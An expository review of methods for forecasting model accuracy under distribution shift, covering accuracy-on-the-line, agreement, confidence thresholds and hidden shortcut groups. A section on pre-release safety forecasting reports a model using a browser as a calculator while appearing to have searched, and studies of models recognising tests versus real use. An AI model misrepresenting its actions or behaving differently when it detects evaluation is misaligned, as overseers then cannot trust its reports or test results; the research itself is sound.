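Even a mild shift can lower accuracy. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested ten language models on school maths problems that require adding several numbers, using 50 templates made from such problems that could be extended with more clauses, and so more numbers to add. The models' accuracy fell as the problems grew. Someone forecasting from only the scores on the original problems would have had to assume something about how fast it would fall.

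A forecast can assume smoothness, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the result. If a model gets 40% of twenty-digit sums right, and its accuracy changes by at most two points with each extra digit, it must get between 30% and 50% right at twenty-five digits. The range widens as the sums get longer. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee successful extrapolation, which depend on smoothness, on how far the new inputs lie outside the old range, and on how much the shift affects them. Smoothness can fail for reasons unrelated to the task, as when GPT-5 did better on sums whose length was divisible by three.

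A forecaster can also assume that a new task combines familiar parts in a simple way. With this assumption, someone who has tested a model on long sums in English and short sums in French might forecast its accuracy on long sums in French. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) relies on both this kind of assumption and smoothness.

A forecaster can also use results from other models. If twenty earlier models each lost about half their accuracy when addition problems grew from twenty to forty digits, the forecaster may expect the next model to do the same. The forecaster does not need to know how any of these models adds, but must assume that the new one resembles the others in whatever caused the loss.

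Knowing the process can also supply the missing assumption, sometimes more convincingly. Someone who knows that a model does arithmetic by carrying from column to column has reason to expect similar results at untested lengths, provided each step keeps working. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks that all predicted well on the inputs covered by their training but behaved differently from one another between those inputs. It adds that a translation-invariant network, whose answer stays the same when its input is moved, behaves predictably on moved inputs even outside its training range. Someone who knows that a network has this design can predict this without testing any moved inputs.

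Partial knowledge of the process may not be enough. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after additional training on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were readable from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of their sum was nearly absent from it. Accuracy collapsed on longer numbers even with better internal representations. To add longer numbers, a model has to both represent them and apply the procedure to them, and a forecaster who has confirmed only one of these abilities can't assume the other.

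### Targets that nobody can sample in advance

Future inputs are the most common example, since developers have to decide whether to release a model before its users have written anything to it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried using recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model as a substitute. They had the new model write the next reply and counted several kinds of misbehaviour, then counted again in real conversations after the release.

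Their forecast assumes that people will keep writing the same sorts of things. To measure how much error this introduced for GPT-5.4, they had the model reply both to older conversations and to ones from its own release, keeping everything else the same. They concluded that if this had been the only source of error, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. One kind of misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something, was 21 times as common as they had predicted.

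Older conversations were a worse substitute. With a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error across models rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, such as access to new tools.

Very rare inputs make forecasting hard even when the distribution stays the same. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Jones and colleagues handle this by assuming a shape for the tail. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model will produce a particular harmful output, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They transform p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such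 scores are. They then extend the line to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger collection is to produce the harmful output.

One forecasting method used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method requires no knowledge of the model's solution process, but it assumes that the fitted line continues beyond the data and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones.

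The last kind of target is real use that a model can distinguish from a test. If its behaviour depends on that distinction, a larger test will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested. Recent models often can make the distinction when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records from both tests and real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC here is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

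Models can recognise a test without acting on it, and the measured effects on behaviour so far are often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. It is reasonable to assume that test results for such models roughly carry over to real use, though a small average effect could still include a rare but serious change in behaviour.

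Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real conversations. GPT-5.2 flagged Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests about as often as it flagged real ones. But this works only for tasks that people already use models for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform in real use yet. Testers have no real examples of such tasks to copy, and a model given one could reasonably suspect a test.

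## Forecasting average accuracy from outcomes alone

No method can forecast accuracy under every shift, but a forecaster may only need one that works for common shifts. Researchers have devised several methods that predict average accuracy fairly well without knowing the model's solution process. They developed these methods mostly on image classifiers, between 2021 and 2024, and have since tried some on language models.

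### Accuracy on the line

One approach is to look at how other models coped with the same shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this with more than 3,000 trained models. A forecaster can use their procedure as follows:

1. Collect many models that learned the same task from source data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on a labelled source test and a labelled target test.
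3. Apply the probit transform to every accuracy, plot each model as a point, and fit a straight line.
4. Measure a new model's source accuracy and read its target accuracy off the line.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which brings the points much closer to a straight line.

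Suppose the fitted line is

probit(target accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(source accuracy) − 0.6.

A new model gets 90% on the source test. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55, which is the probit of 71%. The same invented line gives these forecasts for other models:

| Source accuracy | Forecast target accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 45% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 71% |
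| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 93% |

Miller and colleagues found lines that fit well for many real shifts. In the table below, R² is the share of variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for, and equals 1 if every model lies exactly on the line.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
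| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another source with the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a larger photo collection | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-drawn objects | The same task with different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

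These results are good evidence that a forecaster can sometimes predict a model's accuracy under distribution shift without knowing its solution process. The CIFAR-10 models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a photo by finding similar ones in the training data, as well as random forests and several kinds of neural network. These models work in very different ways but fell on the same line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved it along that line.

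A high R² doesn't guarantee a small error, because R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. If the transformed target accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 0.8 × √0.01 = 0.08 on the probit scale, or about three percentage points for the model forecast at 71%.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also report shifts with no clear linear relationship between source and target accuracy. In one of these, Camelyon17, classifiers have to find breast cancer in tissue images, and the target images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

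Adding a simple kind of random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos gave an R² of only 0.44. If the standard deviation were again 0.8, the typical error would be 0.6 on the probit scale, so the model forecast at 71% could score as low as 48% or as high as 88%.

On iWildCam, where models identify animals in photos from automatic cameras, the results fell along two lines. Models first trained on ImageNet followed one (R² of 0.88), and models trained only on the animal photos followed the other much more loosely (R² of 0.54). A forecaster therefore has to know something about a model's training to choose the right line, but this is much less than knowing how the model recognises animals.

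Miller and colleagues can explain part of this pattern with a simple model of the data. Inputs from two classes form round Gaussian clouds of width σ, centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ has a probit-scaled accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The classifier's new accuracy satisfies

probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy) + β θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

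The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but it is tiny when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to θ.

This reasoning assumes that the shift doesn't depend on the classifier. Someone who knew θ could choose Δ to lower accuracy as much as possible, and the line could disappear. The line can also disappear if the noise changes the shape of the clouds. This may explain the result for noisy photos, since R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the photos.

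### Replacing labels with agreement

Anyone with the labelled target data needed to fit the line can usually test the new model on it directly, so the line is mainly useful when the test is expensive to run again or the new model doesn't exist yet. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate the line without target labels.

They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Nobody needs to know the right answers to measure it. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. This gives the following procedure:

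1. Take several neural networks trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on source inputs and on unlabelled target inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each network's source accuracy into a target accuracy.

In the invented example, a pair that agrees on 88% of source inputs would agree on about 68% of target inputs, and a pair that agrees on 70% would agree on about 45%. The forecaster can recover the slope of 0.9 and the intercept of −0.6 from enough such pairs. Applying them to a network with 90% source accuracy gives the same 71% target accuracy as before, without using any target labels.

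On CIFAR-10.1, another repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection, Baek and colleagues found that the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 90% source accuracy, the accuracy line would give a forecast of 80.6% and the agreement line 81.4%. The lines matched less closely on CIFAR-10.2, where the forecasts for the same network would be 75.7% and 80.2%.

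A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the target. For two networks, the average of their probit-scaled target accuracies should equal

probit(target agreement) + a × [average probit(source accuracy) − probit(source agreement)],

where a is the slope. Every pair supplies one such equation, and with three or more networks the forecaster can solve for each network's accuracy. The average error was at most about two percentage points on seven of the eight datasets where the line held, and 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2.

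The method also lets a forecaster see when its forecast is likely to be unreliable. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (R² of 0.23 for agreement). A forecaster would see the scatter in agreement before collecting any labels and know not to trust the forecast, which was off by 5.5 points on average.

Nobody has shown that agreement must follow accuracy in this way. Two networks can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. If a shift makes them share more mistakes, agreement falls less than accuracy and the forecast is too high. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes didn't match for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, even when those models' accuracies lay on the usual line.

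### Building an ensemble from foundation models

Shared mistakes became a bigger concern with foundation models, which developers train on huge general datasets and then adapt to a task with a little further training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may remain too similar for the method to work.

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of making the copies differ. They gave each copy a different random final layer before fine-tuning, showed the copies the training examples in different orders, or trained them on different random subsets of the examples. Only the random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed too much on the target, so a forecaster would have overestimated their accuracy.

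For GPT-2 answering questions about Amazon reviews, the average forecasting error was 6% of the true score with random final layers, 10% with different orders and 16% with different subsets. For a version of the image model CLIP on corrupted photos, the corresponding errors were 15%, 37% and 36%.

Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, which had different pretraining text. All the models lay on the same accuracy line, and the agreement line matched it.

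But the method did not reliably predict the performance of pretrained models used without fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation because many people now use language models just by prompting them.

### Average thresholded confidence

When there is only one model, the forecaster can use its confidence. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and Garg and colleagues use these probabilities in the method mentioned earlier, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

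1. Give each source example a confidence score, such as the probability of the model's preferred answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source examples scoring below it equals the model's source error rate.
3. Score the unlabelled target examples in the same way.
4. Forecast that the model's target accuracy will equal the share scoring above the threshold.

For example, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 source examples right, the forecaster sets the threshold so that 200 of the 1,000 score below it. If 350 of 1,000 target examples score below the same threshold, the forecast is 65%.

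The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the source data, 60 wrong answers could score above it as long as 60 right answers score below it. The forecast for the target data is exact if these two groups are also equal in size there. If more wrong answers score above the threshold than right answers score below it, the forecast is too high by the difference.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four earlier methods, such as averaging the model's confidence or measuring how often two separately trained copies disagree. On new collections of ImageNet-style photos, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. On a new collection of CIFAR-10 photos, ATC was off by 2.9 points and the best earlier method by 4.8. They describe ATC as two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

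The method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. Its average errors on four such datasets ranged from 7 to 18 points, and the earlier methods did even worse.

ATC may work even if the forecaster doesn't know which cues a model uses. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that relies partly on a shortcut, a cue that often but not always points to the right answer. As the shortcut becomes less reliable, wrong answers and low-confidence answers increase in the same proportion, so the forecast remains correct. The proof assumes the distribution of the genuine cue stays the same. If that cue weakens, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

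Unlike agreement, ATC has no built-in way to signal that its estimates may be wrong. In the comparison by Baek and colleagues, it was about as accurate as their method on most datasets where the linear relationship held, but its estimates were off by about 12 percentage points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

Each method uses some information besides the new model's source accuracy, and has to assume something about how the shift affects it:

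| Method | Target labels | Other information | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the line | Needed for the other models | Scores of many models trained for the same task | The new model lies on the others' line |
| Agreement on the line | None | Answers from several sufficiently different networks | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line |
| ATC | None | The model's confidence in each answer | Confident mistakes and unconfident right answers stay equally common |

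None of this describes the steps a model takes to reach an answer. But a model's confidence can be misleading for the same reason as its answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises label-free methods for relying only on evidence from the model under test, and adds a foundation model as a second source.

### Confidence in language models

A language model's answer can contain many tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own probability, so a forecaster has to turn these probabilities into one score. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested ATC with 17 such scores on nine open models and ten sets of maths and science questions. They set the threshold using one to four of the question sets and forecast accuracy on the rest.

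The best score was the model's greatest uncertainty at any point in its answer, which gave a median error of about 8 percentage points. The average log-probability of the tokens, a more obvious choice, gave an error of 17 points. An error of 8 points is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to choose between two models with similar accuracy.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained small classifiers to estimate from several of these scores whether an answer was right. The choice of labelled questions mattered more than the classifier's design. The median error was between 20 and 27 points, depending on the language model, when they trained on one question set, and between 6 and 16 points when they trained on four. Combining very easy and very hard questions worked better than using two sets of medium difficulty.

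The forecast for a whole question set could be accurate even when the classifier was barely better than chance on individual answers, because its errors cancelled out in the average.

Performance in open-ended conversations was harder to forecast. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers tried to forecast the average grade in each of 11 categories of request. Their forecasts followed the grades closely for four of the nine models but showed no clear relationship to them for the other five. Success on the maths and science questions didn't indicate which group a model would fall into.

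Sometimes it is enough to know which datasets a model will do worst on. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) predicts individual errors, counts them in each dataset, and checks whether the counts rank the datasets correctly. Ranking is easier than forecasting accuracy, since a forecast that is ten points too high on every dataset still ranks them correctly.

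Companies also use confidence to decide which answers to accept without human review. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), 95% of the answers above a fixed threshold were right on familiar datasets, but only 88% were right on six new ones. The model's overall accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. The score still ranked answers better than competing scores did, but errors among accepted answers were more than twice as common as someone relying on the old error rate would have expected.

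### Agreement in language models

A forecaster can ask a language model the same question many times and measure how often it gives its most common answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that this self-agreement tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

A forecast from outcomes alone can still be badly wrong for a particular model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family. On a set of difficult science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The rank correlations between self-agreement and correctness were all positive, but they ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

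In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so models from different companies don't necessarily make independent mistakes. Baek and colleagues' method can work even if models share some mistakes, because it relies on how agreement changes between source and target. It would fail if the shift made shared mistakes more common.

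### Which models and which targets to sample

A fitted line is useful only for models that resemble the ones used to fit it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares language models' benchmark accuracy with how consistent their answers are when questions are reworded. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among larger models (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller ones (−0.51). A line fitted to the larger models would therefore get the direction wrong for the smaller ones.

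Results on one new distribution may also be little help in predicting results on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. They subtracted the score predicted from in-distribution accuracy, then checked whether a model that did better than expected on one dataset also did so on others.

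There was no consistent pattern, and the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The largest OPT model averaged 86% on one new dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers should test on several out-of-distribution datasets. Doing better than the line on one shift is therefore no good reason for a forecaster to expect the same on the next.

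Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines five measures of the shape of models' internal representations. Once in-distribution loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was known, none of them added more than 0.02 to the R² of forecasts for unfamiliar text. This supports using outcomes over those particular measures, which don't describe how a model solves a task.

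The hardest recent test of label-free methods used models that answer questions about images. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked models whether an object was present, and used nine label-free methods, including ATC and model agreement, to choose among 21 models. On ordinary questions, the best of the nine methods chose models that were on average 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the best available. But when most questions in the OpenImages collection asked about missing objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room, the gap was 11.6 points, compared with 11.1 for choosing at random.

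Another test with 30 models used images with text denying that a visible object was there. The model chosen by confidence scored more than 40 points below the best one. The misled models remained confident, averaging 0.86 compared with 0.94 on unaltered images.

Mohammad and Younis did better by measuring how much each model relied on such cues and estimating how often the cues would mislead it. On the misleading OpenImages questions, the model they chose was 0.8 points behind the best one. However, testing the models directly on 650 labelled target questions came within 0.4 points of their method, which also used 650 labelled questions to calibrate its estimates. Their advantage was that they could reuse the same 650 labelled questions for every test set from that collection, whether its questions were ordinary or misleading.

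## Checking whether the average hides shortcuts

Even when a line fits many models' average accuracies, the better models can do worse on some group of inputs. Suppose the new inputs fall into two groups, one with four fifths of them and the other with one fifth. Model A scores 70% on the larger group and 60% on the smaller, so its average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68%. Model B, which did better in-distribution, scores 82% and 40%, for an average of 73.6%. A forecast that B would have the higher average would be correct, but B's accuracy on the smaller group is 20 points lower than A's.

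The average can hide a large drop in accuracy on the smaller group. B is 12 points more accurate than A on the larger group, so it could be up to 48 points less accurate on the smaller one without its average falling below A's. The averages of a dozen models spaced evenly between A and B would rise in a nearly straight line.

The forecast goes wrong when the mix of groups changes. If the smaller group grows from 20% of the inputs to 37.5%, the two models tie at about 66%. If it grows to half, A scores 65% and B scores 61%.

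A shortcut could easily produce these numbers. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of photos in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model that relies on the background will do well on most of them but may call a camel on grass a cow. Researchers call such an unreliable link between a cue and the right answer a spurious correlation. If B relies on the background more than A does, it will do better than A on the usual photos and worse on the unusual ones.

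A tester who suspects that a model relies on the background can sort the photos by background and measure the model's accuracy on each group. Finding a shortcut is harder when nobody knows which cue to check.

### How OODSelect finds hidden groups

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, designed a method called OODSelect for this situation. It requires labelled target data and a great many models, but no information about how the models work:

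1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same source data, and measure each one's source accuracy.
2. Record which target examples each model gets right.
3. Pick a number S, and search for the S target examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy.
4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

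correlation(source accuracy, weighted target accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)².

The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to S, and λ sets how strictly. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal, meaning models with higher source accuracy tend to do worse on the subset. The table shows the largest subset that met this standard in each of seven target sets. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it.

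| Target set | Size of subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments, online comments to judge as toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photos of common objects | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
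| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, animals in camera-trap photos | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often gave stronger reversals. With 30,000 of the X-rays, both correlations were −0.99.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but the largest subsets from PACS and hospital 5 have positive rank correlations, so a few outlying models probably caused those two reversals. A smaller subset of 15,000 images from hospital 5 did reverse on both measures.

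A correlation also doesn't show how many points the better models lose. The X-ray subset makes up 77% of the data, so a model that scores 5 points lower on it than another model must score about 17 points higher on the remaining X-rays to match the other model's average. Since the overall correlation is strongly positive, the typical loss on such a large subset is probably modest, but a model could lose many more points on a small subset without its average falling much.

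### Whether the hidden groups are real

A search through 70,000 examples will always find some on which the better models happened to do worse. For OODSelect, the researchers therefore used 60% of their models for the search, 20% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Chance patterns in the first group's answers would be unlikely to recur in the last group.

Similar models, such as a network and a deeper version of it, could still easily make the same mistakes. So the researchers repeated the X-ray search, keeping whole families of designs apart. The correlation was weaker, but they reached the same conclusion.

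They also compared each selected subset with others of the same size. Random subsets kept correlations between 0.79 and 0.99 at the sizes in the table. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation with source accuracy was usually close to zero, because nearly every model fails on them and accuracy hardly varies. For the X-rays, the hardest 7,500 examples had a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose.

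These checks are good evidence that the reversals aren't accidents of the search, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause them, because wrong labels could have a similar effect. If someone labelled a cow as a camel, an accurate model will answer "cow" and be marked wrong, while a poor model will sometimes answer "camel" and be marked right. The same thing could happen if the new hospital labels borderline X-rays differently from the old hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the comparison with the hardest examples as evidence against label noise, but it mainly excludes examples that almost every model gets wrong.

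Knowing what the groups contain would help to settle this. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the whole set, while the share with no finding was almost the same in both. Most of the other datasets have no such records. The researchers asked AI models to describe what the selected photos had in common and got answers such as "frost" and "motion blur", but this didn't work consistently.

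A forecaster can therefore know that a hidden group exists without being able to recognise its members. That makes it hard to estimate how common they will be next month, and the example of A and B shows how much a forecast can depend on their frequency.

The groups also depend on the models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which handle both images and text, without training them on the source data. For these models, the correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that the models avoid shortcuts, because their training data may have included both the source and target images, or neither.

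### How the choice of models can hide a reversal

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found reversals by choosing models differently, whereas OODSelect finds them by choosing examples. They used Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had seen no clear linear trend.

They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes were associated with slightly higher source accuracy and lower target accuracy. The decline became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

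Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks on one chart, using only the ordinary models trained for ten passes over the data. The downward trend disappeared, and the points formed a vertical scatter like the one in an earlier study. Each network still had its own downward trend, but the networks differed so much in target accuracy that pooling them hid these trends. The team also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

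On Camelyon17, one study found no clear line, another found downward-sloping lines, and a third found a correlation of 0.99 for hospital 4. So whether accuracy follows a line depends on which models the researchers plot, as well as on the shift. A line fitted across many different networks is not a reliable guide for deciding how long to train a single network.

### Curved lines and misleading agreement

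Sometimes the relationship is regular but curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which one group of images was much more common than another. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. The common group typically made up 90% of the training images but only half of the target images.

In a plot of accuracy on the rare group against accuracy on the common group, the models lay along a crescent. Across models in datasets with a shortcut, as accuracy on the common group increased, accuracy on the rare group fell until a turning point and then rose. The probit transform straightened the curve for the three datasets without a shortcut but not for the three with one.

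The best evidence that the shortcut causes the curve comes from a controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues. The task was to classify images of birds, horses, planes and cars as air or land. They kept the training set at 10,000 images, with fixed numbers of animals and vehicles, and varied only how strongly being a vehicle correlated with one of the two labels. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger.

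Shortcuts also make the agreement method overestimate accuracy, because they lead models to make the same mistakes, such as calling an indoor dog a cat. Liang and colleagues found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly in datasets without shortcuts but was systematically higher than accuracy in datasets with shortcuts.

In a broader comparison, *ODP Bench* (2025) tested label-free predictors of accuracy, including ATC and agreement, and found that most did well on artificial image corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

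### How wrong labels can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified three conditions that together can turn a rising line into a falling one. The training data must contain wrong labels, the model must memorise them, and the data must have many nuisance features, which are input features unrelated to the task.

Their largest experiment used satellite images of 30 kinds of object, in a version of the dataset where the region of the world was a clue to the kind of object. They trained more than 400 models, some on data whose labels they had corrupted with a probability of 0.5.

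| Training labels | Does the model fit every training label? | Source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rise together |
| Corrupted | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| Corrupted | No, for example because training stopped early | Rise together, but less closely |

The regional shortcut alone was therefore not enough to reverse the line. Further tests indicated that wrong labels without a shortcut weren't enough in these datasets either. (A shortcut helps because a model that relies on it may treat the harder, genuine features as a nuisance.)

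The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. To fit a mislabeled example, it has to use whatever features happen to distinguish that example from the others, so it gives small weights to many irrelevant features. A distribution shift can then change many of these features at once.

Suppose a classifier gets an input right by a margin of 2 and gives each of k irrelevant features a weight of 0.1. The shift changes each feature independently, by −0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The margin then changes by −0.05k on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1√k. If the changes are normally distributed, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1% with 20 irrelevant features, 50% with 40, and 99.9% with 100. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this chance, which approaches 1 as the number of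 irrelevant features grows, provided the shift reduces the margin on average.

More data can make this worse. Even when the rate of wrong labels is low, a larger dataset contains more of them for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments with noisy labels, target accuracy fell as the dataset grew, while source accuracy rose. The satellite experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but its corruption probability of 0.5 is extreme, so it doesn't show that reversals are common. A forecaster can check for the danger by finding out how reliable the training labels were and whether the model fits all of them, which doesn't require studying the model's solution process.

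### Which shifts are a fair test

A rising line might mean that models don't rely on shortcuts, or only that the shortcuts still work on the new data. For example, one classifier might recognise cows and camels by shape and be right 85% of the time everywhere, while another uses only the background, which matches the animal in 95% of the training photos. If the background matches in 90% of the new photos, the second classifier is still five points more accurate. The new photos reveal its weakness only if the background matches in fewer than 85% of them.

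*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions that a shift must meet to expose reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets them. A benchmark is misspecified if it is meant to test for shortcuts but its shift doesn't meet these conditions. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. The shift must either reverse the link between the misleading cue and the answer or weaken it enough relative to the noise.

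Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and most failed this standard because they showed accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues' line fitted well on one WILDS dataset, the satellite images of FMoW. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that FMoW's test images come from later years but do not reverse the misleading link between label and region found in the training data. The good fit is therefore little evidence about what would happen if that link changed.

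Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, does meet the condition. In its original version, colour usually indicates the right answer in training and the wrong one in the test. *Spawrious* criticises it as too simple to represent real shortcuts. Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds against different backgrounds, is more realistic. Teney and colleagues found a clear trade-off between source and target accuracy on it.

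Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic changes who comes to hospital and why, so it may break long-standing links between incidental features and diagnoses.

A weakness of the audit is that its evidence is a correlation across models. A line implies that the shift didn't meet the conditions for the models tested, but Teney and colleagues showed that choosing different models can make a line disappear. The absence of a line doesn't prove that the test is fair either. Miller and colleagues' line largely disappeared when they added random noise to photos, which needn't involve a shortcut.

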